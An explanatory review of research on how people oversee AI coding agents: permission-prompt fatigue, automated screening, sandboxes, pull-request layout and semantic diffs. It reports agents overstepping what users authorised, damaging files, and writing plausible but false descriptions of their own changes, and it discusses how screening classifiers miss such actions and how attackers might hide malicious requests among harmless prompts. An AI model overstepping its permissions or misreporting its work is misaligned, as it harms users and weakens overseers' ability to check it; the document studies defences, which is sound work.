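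The experiments show similar gaps. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye tracker showed only that they looked at it for longer. Another 20 said the label had not changed their approach, but they too tended to give some extra attention to the labelled passages or the prompt. Their employers' policies seem to have been little help. Khojah and colleagues found that companies ask engineers to verify AI-written code more carefully without explaining what this means, so engineers improvise.

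In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found a comparable effect from a label unrelated to AI. They had 37 students review six patches to a Java charting library, each labeled high or low priority. The label affected how long the students took, and they rated high-priority patches as better quality even though the researchers had controlled for quality. The label did not affect whether the students accepted a patch, and they did not report being influenced by it. The paper's description of its method includes a passage and a figure that seem to come from a different experiment, so these results deserve less weight than the others.

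Self-reports still have some value. Balepur and colleagues' agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, but preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Students' ratings of their own understanding also correlated with their scores. In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, participants who said that the source of a patch did not affect their decision never switched.

People can also be confidently wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure. So a team that wants to know whether its reviewers understand what they approve needs to test them as well as ask them.

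### The experiments that are missing

None of these experiments tested reviewers on the kind of change that now fills companies' review queues. Khojah and colleagues used no AI-written code. The other two recent experiments used real AI output, but it came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the best current models. Better agents probably make fewer obvious mistakes, which should help, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for reviewers to notice. The existing results can't show which effect is larger.

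The changes were also small. Singh and colleagues asked about individual revisions, Khojah and colleagues used short self-contained files, and Iannone and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerabilities confined to one file. Yabesi and colleagues came closer to ordinary work by letting participants explore a large code base and run its tests, but the patches were short. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 17 practitioners helped design a review process for AI-written changes across several files, and 43 others answered a follow-up survey. Design work and a survey can show what reviewers want, but not how many faults they would catch.

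The most serious omission from these studies is known defects. Apart from experiments that vary the size or order of a change or add an AI reviewer's comments, only Singh and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong changes under different labels. Even their measure of complexity covers only the code being reviewed. The shop's timeout is very simple code, yet a reviewer could understand the whole diff and still approve the change that causes the outage.

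A better experiment would have professionals review agent-written pull requests in a code base they know and let them run the software. Some of the changes would contain defects, including ones whose effects appear in a different file or only under heavy load. Researchers would count the defects that reviewers caught and the sound changes they rejected, and ask the reviewers, with the diff still open, what each change would do. The defects should come from real agent-written changes that teams later had to undo, because a defect planted by a researcher may be easier to spot than one that has already got past a reviewer.

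## Why do repeated approvals become automatic?

Most participants in those experiments judged only a handful of changes. A developer directing a coding agent can face more permission prompts than that in ten minutes, nearly all for harmless commands, while trying to do other work. Psychologists studied each of these conditions before coding agents existed, but mostly with tasks very different from reading a command or a diff.

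### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and complacency (not monitoring a machine closely enough), two failures that researchers had usually studied separately. The review explains both in terms of attention. Complacency sets in when people are doing several things at once and their own tasks compete with the machine for attention. A developer who answers an agent's prompts while writing an email is in this situation. The same developer might catch a problem if they had nothing else to do.

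Researchers have hardly tested this for software. Singh and colleagues found no sign of automation bias when they labelled revisions as AI-written, but reviewing seems to have been their participants' only task, and complacency arises when people have other tasks to do at the same time. It is still reasonable to extrapolate the idea to permission prompts.

### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people miss more targets when targets are rare. WBUR (2011) illustrates the laboratory results with luggage scans. If 20 of 40 bags contain a weapon, a typical searcher misses about four of the weapons. If the same 20 bags are among 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

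Professionals show the effect too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30 percent of a set of cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when it was common. Trying harder may not help much, because people have little voluntary control over the effect, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of that gap may have had other causes, since the rare and common items were different.

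All of this evidence comes from searching pictures. Someone looking for a gun knows roughly what it looks like, but a harmful command can look just like a safe one and do damage only because of where it runs. The effect probably carries over to reviewing changes to some extent, but nobody seems to have measured it by varying how often bad changes appear in a review queue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts on 80 people, but half of the requests were malicious, and the paper recommends that future studies vary this share.

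Reviewers may also wrongly approve some changes because they answer too quickly rather than because they fail to see the problem. If so, letting them undo their last click would catch a few of these mistakes, but an approved command usually runs immediately.

### Getting used to the question

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which has found that repeated exposure can reduce attention. Habituation depends on how often people see a prompt, regardless of how rarely they should refuse it.

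This mechanism has the most direct support in software. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more agent pull requests as they gained experience, although they may have learned that the agents were reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem because the right answer was known. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

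The decline fits habituation, but tiredness would produce the same pattern, and developers use the term "approval fatigue" for both. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and they may be more careful in their own work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its own automated screening. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands the company describes as clearly dangerous.

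### What do people do with permission prompts?

Asking for approval while the agent works is one of the most common safeguards. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found it in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve automatically, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of commands if 99 percent were harmless.

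Many users avoid being asked for permission. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any program it can write in that language.

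Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at what can follow. They analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 reports, in two ways that sometimes overlapped:

- In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, typically by switching on a "YOLO mode" that never asks.
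- In 31 reports, the prompt did not give users enough information to make a decision.

A user who approves automatically might have caught the problem by reading the prompt, but careful reading does not help when the prompt is uninformative. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains, and the prompt shows none of it. Reducing fatigue would therefore not prevent the failures caused by uninformative prompts. The reports can't show how much riskier it is to switch prompts off, because nobody counted the sessions in which users did so and nothing went wrong.

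Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed others. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

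These self-reports may overstate how carefully people read prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of a different permission system, only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. That sample is too small to settle the matter. Seventy-seven percent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the prompt shows that the command will do one of these things.

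### The arithmetic of limited attention

Suppose the agent working on the online shop produces 200 approval prompts in a week, and two of them are for harmful commands. A developer who sees all 200 catches 30 percent of the harmful commands, so on average 1.4 get through. Now suppose a filter lets most commands run without approval and shows the developer only 20 prompts, which include 90 percent of the harmful commands. With fewer prompts to read, the developer catches 80 percent of the harmful commands they see. On average, 0.2 harmful commands run without review and the developer misses 0.36 of the 1.8 they see, so 0.56 get through in total.

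In general, if there are H harmful commands, the filter shows a share f of them and the developer catches a share d of those shown, then H × (1 − f × d) get through. The filter helps only if f × d is larger than the share the developer would have caught when seeing everything. These invented cases show how easily the result reverses:

| Case | Harm shown | Share of shown harm caught | Harmful commands missed, of 2 |
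|---|---|---|---|
| all 200 prompts, tired developer | 100% | 30% | 1.40 |
| 20 prompts, attention improves | 90% | 80% | 0.56 |
| 20 prompts, attention stays the same | 90% | 30% | 1.46 |
| 20 prompts, poor filter | 30% | 80% | 1.52 |
| all 200 prompts, careful developer | 100% | 80% | 0.40 |

The calculation treats all harm as equally serious, so the average can look good even if the one command the filter misses deletes the customer database. Its least certain assumption is that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts.

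Reducing the number of approval prompts did not by itself make people more careful in one experiment. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the overreaching ones. For another group, an automated check cut the prompts to ten, including all seven overreaching actions, but that group blocked only 54 percent. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so a filter could still help when there are 200.

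Simulations show the benefit of fewer approval requests more clearly because they assume that reviewers tire. In Turan (2026), *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20 percent. When this reviewer sees all 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones get through. At the best setting, a filter passes 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent of all dangerous actions get through, including those the filter missed. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying a malicious request among harmless ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), another simulation, found that the ranking of approval policies changed with the fatigue settings. It concludes that fewer prompts help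 only if the important ones remain.

The example looks less hopeful with Anthropic's figures. If the shop's developer caught 5 percent of harmful commands in a long series of prompts and 17 percent in a short one, a filter that found 89 percent of them would reduce the number missed only from 1.9 to 1.7. If the filter blocked the commands it found instead of asking about them, just 0.22 would get through. People may read a prompt more closely when they know a filter has flagged it, but if they don't, most of the protection comes from blocking.

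### What do the remedies cost?

The evidence for the main remedies is uneven, and the measures below are not comparable with one another.

| Remedy | Main result | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| sandbox | 84% fewer prompts | Anthropic's internal use |
| user-written rules | 20 percentage points less overreach blocked than with approval of every action | 113 people, simulated tasks (Yan) |
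| approval of a whole plan | users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of single prompts | records of Claude Code use (Anthropic) |
| automated screening | 89% of dangerous commands blocked, against 13.6% by people | software and 1,053 people (Anthropic) |
| prompts that show consequences | 24% of unsafe requests approved, against 55% with a plain prompt | 80 people, invented scenarios (Hossain and colleagues) |
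| asking about fewer actions | 42% of dangerous actions get through, against 57% | simulation (Turan) |

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, so most commands can run without a prompt. The 84 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which recommends limiting both file and network access because an agent with open network access could send out any secrets it can read. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that an agent can still damage project files it has permission to edit.

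Sandbox limits can also interfere with ordinary work. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied, the sandbox did not suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, so the agent asked to run the command outside the sandbox. Repeated requests pushed users to switch the sandbox off. The paper proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. The tests do not show that a person would spot the damage in that review, and no system can undo a password leak.

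User-written rules did worst. Yan's participants could set four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 percent for people without rules. Yan can't say why, but writing the rules may have made people feel protected. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once setup time was included. Developers who know their tools might write better rules, though it is discouraging that many allow every Python command.

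Approving a plan lets a person judge the agent's approach before it starts, and the high rejection rate suggests that people read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested how often reviewers catch harmful steps planted in plans. A plan can also leave out a harmful step, and the agent may not follow the plan once it is approved.

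Automated screening has the strongest measured result, but clearly dangerous commands are the easy cases. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite a branch's history. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, the automated reviewer denied 90 percent of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, and sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often.

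Data from real use also offer some support for screening. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with screening. Users were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Screening also makes it harder for people to see what is being decided. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and automated review that they can barely inspect or control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

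Prompts that show an action's consequences address uninformative requests, which the other remedies mostly do not. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. A plain prompt looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both allowed. The redesigned prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the fact that the file was built from raw invoice rows.

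Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The rate fell from 55 percent with a plain prompt to 32.5 percent with a full log of events in time order, then to 24 percent when the same facts were organised around the consequence, though that last drop could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86 percent instead of 92 percent. The redesigned prompt depends on software that traces where data came from, and this software detected 89 percent of violations in a separate test. If it misses one, the reviewer may get a reassuring but wrong explanation.

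These prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for a plain prompt. At 33 seconds each, the shop's developer would need nearly two hours for 200 prompts, but about 11 minutes for 20.

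## How should a change be laid out for its reviewer?

Unlike a plain permission prompt, a pull request already shows the reviewer every changed line, but only a few of those lines matter. Without altering the diff, a team can split a change into smaller ones, put the files in a better order, point out likely trouble spots, or explain what the change is for.

Most experiments on these methods used code written by people. Results that depend on how much a reviewer can read and remember should also apply to agents' changes, since those limits are the same whoever wrote the code. Results that depend on the author's track record are less likely to apply, because a track record means something different for an agent.

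### Small changes and split changes

Reviewers catch a larger share of the defects in small changes than in large ones. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 developers, nearly all of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. They saw 31 lines of code in the small change, and 233 and 490 in the large ones. On average, they found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent of those in the large ones.

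Some defects are easier to spot than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers noticed one kind of mistake, a call that passes two values in the wrong order, in changes of different sizes. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants noticed it. Of the 25 people whose next review was the longest change, nine noticed one such mistake there and eight noticed another. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could explain some of the gap, but this is less likely because the gap was similar whether the longest change came second or third. The researchers could not tell whether large changes overload people or just make them try less hard.

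When a large change is split, the reviewer still has to read all of it. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students about 100 changed lines from a small arcade game. One part added behaviour for an enemy, and the other reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received each part in its own. The researchers had planted three defects.

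| Result for each group of 14 | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| planted defects found, in total | 20 | 17 |
| false alarms, in total | 6 | 1 |
| suggested improvements, in total | 7 | 19 |
| median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the drop in false alarms was statistically significant, and it rests on a difference of five comments. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined pull request objected that only one class used a certain method, when others used it too. Avoiding such mistakes is worthwhile if the author is an agent, which might rewrite sound code in response to a mistaken comment. Splitting did not significantly improve the number of defects found, the time taken or participants' understanding of the change's purpose, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. According to di Biase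 and colleagues, students in an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim did better on review tasks when the changes were separate, and took about as long.

Splitting can also remove context that a reviewer needs. Suppose the online shop's agent raises the payment timeout in one pull request and the maximum number of connections in another. Each looks reasonable and passes its checks, but the first is dangerous without the second. A team should separate unrelated edits and keep together those whose safety depends on each other.

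Project histories offer some weak support for this. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. In pull requests with two or three files, more than 60 percent of the files analysed needed a bug fix the next time someone changed them, compared with 35 percent in pull requests with ten files. The researchers suspect that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. However, they identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, which classed 57 percent of all the files as buggy. That seems far too many to be defects reviewers missed. The result gives some reason to doubt that smaller is always safer, but it doesn't justify aiming for ten files, which the researchers also warn against.

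### Which file comes first?

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, so a file's name affects when a reviewer reaches it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order matters. The researchers wrote a change spanning five files of similar length and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. One defect denied some customers a discount promised in the code's documentation. The other doubled the shipping cost for customers in the United Kingdom. For about half of the 106 participants, the researchers renamed the files so that the two defects swapped places.

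When the discount defect was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants (61 percent) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it was in the last file. The difference for the shipping defect was smaller, 52 percent against 43 percent, and could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them said that position had not affected whether they found the defects, so reviewers probably can't correct for this on their own.

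The same pattern appears in real reviews. In Java pull requests on GitHub, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files drew fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the edits and whether the file was a test. Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that a file's odds of receiving a comment fell by about 9 percent with each extra file in the pull request. They found only a very small effect on later bug fixes. The share of files that soon needed a fix rose from 56.7 percent in first position to 61.5 percent in thirtieth. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so this difference may partly reflect the size of the pull request.

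The better order is harder to identify. Baum and colleagues proposed that a tool should put related parts of a change next to each other and show information before the reviewer needs it, then compared orders that followed these rules with orders that broke them. The median was 10.1 defects found an hour when the order followed the rules and 7.0 when it broke them, but the averages were much closer (9.9 and 9.1) and the difference could easily be due to chance. Twenty-six participants thought the change in the order that broke the rules was more complicated, and 13 thought the other change was.

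The same experiment indirectly supports grouping. Participants took a working memory test that required remembering letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that require combining information from separate parts of the code, but scores made almost no difference to finding defects visible in one place. If the difficulty lies in holding one part in mind while reading another, showing the two together should help. Grouping would not help the online shop, however, if its connection limit is in a file that the agent did not change, because the diff would not include that file.

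Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first or having the author mark where to start. When the author is an agent, the review tool should probably choose where the reviewer starts, because an agent that arranges its own change also decides which part will get the least attention.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Spadini and colleagues tested whether showing reviewers an existing comment that identified a bug would make them miss other types of defect. According to Fregnan and colleagues, it did not, and the comment reminded reviewers of a type of defect that developers do not usually look for.

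Checklists, which reviewers have used since Fagan's inspections, rely on a similar effect. A specific question is likely to help more than a general instruction to be careful. For the shop's change, a good question would be "What else has to wait if this call is slow?" But a checklist covers only the faults its author thought of, and reviewers who see the same questions on every change may get used to them, as people do with permission prompts. Rahman, Codabux and Roy recommend, but did not test, a short checklist for each file to keep reviewers from skipping later files.

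Risk indicators use a project's history to direct reviewers' attention. Gherald, a prototype built by Yu and colleagues, shows how experienced the author is in the project and in the changed files. It also shows how often the changed files and methods have been edited or had bugs. In their experiment, 48 people, 26 of whom had Gherald, ranked three changes to a Java library by risk and then reviewed them.

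| Average result | With Gherald | Without Gherald |
|---|---|---|
| match between risk ranking and actual defects (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| share of known defects found | 30% | 12% |
| known defects found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 |

The improvements in risk ranking and detection were statistically significant. The difference in speed narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0503, against a threshold of 0.05), so it is unclear whether Gherald makes reviewers faster. Yu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 106 participants but ended up with fewer than half that many. Detection was poor in both groups. Half of the participants with Gherald found none of the known defects, as did 17 of the 22 without it.

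These results show the effect of accurate warnings, because the researchers chose changes whose actual defects matched Gherald's scores. In practice, warnings are often wrong. An existing defect predictor that the team tried before building Gherald caught only 17 percent of the defective changes in one project and 12 percent in another. A reassuring score on a defective change might lead a reviewer to look less closely than they would with no score, but this experiment could not test that.

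Some of Gherald's information would also mislead reviewers when an agent wrote the change. An agent's account may have hundreds of merged changes, which would make it look like an experienced author, but a reviewer could infer little from that number about whether the agent understands the file it just edited. If the agent works through a developer's account, the tool would measure the developer's experience instead. The history of the files would still be useful because it doesn't depend on who wrote the current change. If the shop's payment settings had caused outages before, a reviewer would have good reason to spend more than three seconds on a one-line edit to them.

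### Can a reviewer rely on the description?

Coding agents describe their pull requests in different styles. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 33,596 pull requests by five agents, measuring features such as length, headings, lists and polite phrases. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists. People merged 83 percent of its pull requests, and the median time to merge or close one was about a minute. GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions with many blocks of code. People merged 43 percent of its pull requests, and the median time to merge or close one was 13 hours.

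Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change sooner, but they make no causal claim. The description is unlikely to be the main reason for Codex's results, since a minute leaves little time to read one and check it against the code. Codex may receive easier tasks, and many developers merge its work themselves. A faster merge would not show that the description had made review more effective, because a persuasive description could also speed up the approval of a bad change.

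An agent's description is a claim about its own change. If the agent misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding is likely to shape both the code and the description, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "Raises the payment timeout to 30 seconds so that slow responses no longer cause failed checkouts. Other customers are not affected." The reviewer can confirm the new timeout from the diff, but only a test could show whether checkouts stop failing. The reviewer should also have asked whether the change affects other customers, but the agent has already said, falsely, that it does not.

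*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but invented, and that agents present risky and safe parts of a change with the same confidence. Human authors also write misleading descriptions, but a reviewer can ask a colleague what they were thinking and learn over time what that colleague tends to get wrong. A reviewer can still use an agent's description as a list of statements to check, and can look for edits it doesn't mention. The original request is a better standard for judging whether the change does what someone wanted, because the agent did not write it.

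### A three-level review

Heander and colleagues combined several of these methods in a design for reviewing agents' multi-file changes. They began with a workshop in which 17 practitioners described what made such reviews difficult. Participants considered trust problems the most dangerous. Reviewers could not tell which parts of a change deserved attention, so they felt they had to read everything equally carefully. Seven of the practitioners returned for a second workshop and sketched a three-level workflow.

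1. **Overview.** The reviewer starts with the whole change. They can look at a diagram of the affected parts of the system, a diagram of how data moves between them, or a walk-through in which the agent explains its choices. Another view shows how much text the model processed for each part, as a hint that it may have neglected one part or made another too complicated.
2. **File analysis.** The reviewer then goes through the files one at a time. Each file and line has a risk rating based on how often people have changed it. A second AI model, called the judge, marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights. A "security cage" restricts what the agent can do on the reviewer's machine and provides a safe place to run checks.
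3. **Code snippets.** Finally, the tool divides the change into chunks. A chunk is the smallest group of edits that can go in together without breaking the build or the tests, even if the edits are in different files. The reviewer sees each chunk beside the part of the request and the part of the agent's reasoning that led to it, and decides on it separately.

This order makes sense because a reviewer who knows how the parts fit together can better judge a single line. But the design's treatment of rarely changed files as riskier is questionable, since Gherald gives more weight to files that change often. The two tools could therefore give the same file opposite ratings, and a team would need to check which rule fits its own history of faults.

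The definition of a chunk has a similar weakness. If the shop's tests never simulate a stalled payment company, either the longer timeout or the higher connection limit could go in alone without breaking a test. The tool would present them as independent chunks, and a reviewer could accept only the dangerous one. The overview might prevent this if its diagram showed that all the waiting customers share the same connections, but if the agent draws the diagram, the reviewer has to check that too.

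To evaluate the design, Heander and colleagues built a partly interactive prototype and showed practitioners a video of it. They received 97 survey responses but discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. The remaining 43 people rated the levels between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5 on average, with the code snippets rated highest. Sixty-three percent expected the tool to reduce the overall review effort, and 52 percent expected it to make trustworthiness easier to judge. The security cage was less popular because several people thought that such limits belonged in the agent's own settings. Five respondents wanted to move freely between views instead of following a fixed sequence.

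These answers support building a working version, but the respondents did not review anything with the prototype, and about a third of them had taken part in the earlier workshops.

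## What can a semantic diff of code show?

Most of these layouts still show the change as a line diff, which compares the text of two versions line by line without regard to its meaning. A semantic diff compares the versions' structure or behaviour. It can show that a hundred lines only moved, or that changing one character reversed a rule.

Eugene Myers published the standard method for line diffs in 1986. It finds a shortest edit script, the smallest set of deleted and added lines that turns the old file into the new one, and so keeps as many lines as possible in their original order. If the two files have N and M lines and L of them can stay, the script has N + M − 2L edits. GitHub and most other review tools use this method, according to *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024). The display has hardly changed either.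 *Towards Modeling and Improving Human-Centered Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, 2025) traces the two-column view to a tool from 1990.

Suppose the online shop's agent tidies a file. It moves the function that works out shipping costs, renames it and, by mistake, flips a comparison. The left column shows the line diff, and the right column shows how a tree diff could describe the same change:

```
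LINE DIFF                                   TREE EDITS
-def shipping_fee(order):                   move    shipping_fee to below charge
-    if order.total > 50:                   rename  shipping_fee to delivery_fee
-        return 0                           update  > to < in the comparison
-    return 4 + 2 * order.weight
-
 def charge(order):
     result = pay(order.card, order.total)
     log(result)
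     return result
+
+def delivery_fee(order):
+    if order.total < 50:
+        return 0
+    return 4 + 2 * order.weight
```

The shop now charges for shipping orders worth more than 50 and ships smaller orders for free, the reverse of what it did before. Both versions have nine lines, of which four can stay in place, so the line diff has five deletions and five additions. The move alone would produce all ten edits, so flipping the comparison doesn't add any. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to compare two lines that are ten rows apart here and could be hundreds apart in a real file. Git can ignore spacing or colour lines that moved intact, but neither option links `shipping_fee` to `delivery_fee`.

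### Matching trees instead of lines

A tree diff first parses each version into an abstract syntax tree, in which a function contains statements, a statement contains expressions, and so on down to single names and numbers. Reformatting that doesn't change the tree produces no edits.

Falleri, Morandat and colleagues (2014), in *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing*, introduced GumTree, which became the basis for many later tools, according to *BDiff* (2025). On the shipping example it would work roughly like this:

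1. **Match identical pieces, largest first.** GumTree starts at the top of both trees and works down until it finds identical pieces. It matches the whole of `charge`, and then the last line of the shipping function. It skips very small pieces at this stage, because something like `0` could match in many places.
2. **Match the containers.** Working upwards, it pairs two unmatched pieces of the same kind if enough of their contents already match. This pairs the old function with the new one despite the different names.
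3. **Match what is left inside them.** A slower, more exact comparison pairs the two names and the two comparisons.
4. **Derive the edits.** A matched piece in a new position has moved, and one with a new value needs an update. Anything without a match was deleted or added.

The score for a pair of containers is 2 × (matched parts) ÷ (parts in the old container + parts in the new container). If each version of a function had 20 parts and eight already matched, the score would be 16 ÷ 40, or 0.4. GumTree accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold, which Falleri and colleagues set at 0.2 in their worked example and 0.5 in a larger test. GumTree relies on such rules of thumb because finding the shortest script that includes moves is too slow in general. It could therefore describe the example differently, for instance by reporting that `charge` moved up.

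Three people rated GumTree's output for 144 real revisions. A majority thought it explained the change well in 137 cases. A majority also preferred it to a line diff in 66 cases, preferred the line diff in 12 and saw no difference in 61. However, the raters were GumTree's own developers, and they had picked revisions with a single change each, which are the easiest to display. Speed is less of a concern, since GumTree took an average of 20 milliseconds per file on one project and 74 on another.

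### When the shortest description is wrong

Tree diffs can also mislead reviewers. *A Differential Testing Approach for Evaluating Abstract Syntax Tree Mapping Algorithms* (2021) tested GumTree and two similar tools. According to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, it found that GumTree matched some code wrongly in 20 to 29 percent of file revisions, and that the other two tools were no more accurate.

One cause is the preference for short edit scripts. In a change to Facebook's build tool Buck, a developer moved almost the entire body of a function, `getAllPaths`, into a new function, `getAllPathsWork`, and had the old function call the new one. GumTree matched the old function to the new one because they shared the most code, so the diff looked like a rename, which would have misled a reviewer.

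RefactoringMiner avoids this mistake by using knowledge of the programming language, Java. It first pairs functions whose names and parameter types are the same, so the old version of `getAllPaths` is matched with the new one. It then finds that a call to a new function has replaced the missing code, and looks for that code inside the new function. The resulting script is longer but correctly describes the change. The tool also compares all the files in a change together, so it can follow code from one file to another. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built both the tool and a benchmark of 988 commits, on which it was considerably more accurate than earlier tools. The improvement was especially large for refactorings, which are changes to how code is organised, such as renames and moves, that are meant to leave its behaviour alone.

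*RAID* (2021) added refactoring information to GitHub's diffs, and eight professional developers used it for three months. The median number of lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2 for moved code, and from 113 to 55 for code extracted into a new function. Shorter diffs save effort, but they help reviewers catch faults only if they still show every edit inside the moved code. Such edits are common. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite a finding that 46 percent of refactored elements were edited or refactored again in the same commit. If the shop's review tool reported only "function moved and renamed", it would hide the flipped comparison more completely than the line diff did.

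### Do both versions behave the same?

A tree diff shows where code changed, but not how the change affects the program's behavior. *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis* (Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes, 2019) gives an example in JavaScript. A function that computes the longest side of a right-angled triangle used to stop if `a == null || b == null`, meaning that a side was missing. The new version stops if `!a || !b`. This also stops the function when a side is zero, because JavaScript treats zero as false, even though the two conditions look equivalent. With sides of 0 and 4, the old function returns 4 and the new one returns nothing.

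An equivalence checker looks for such cases. It treats the inputs as unknowns, turns each version into formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that gives different outputs. If the solver finds one, the reviewer gets a counterexample. For the shop, it might be an order worth 60 with a weight of 1, which used to ship for free and now costs 6 to ship. This example is much harder to overlook than a flipped sign. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the reviewer can stop looking for differences in the outputs.

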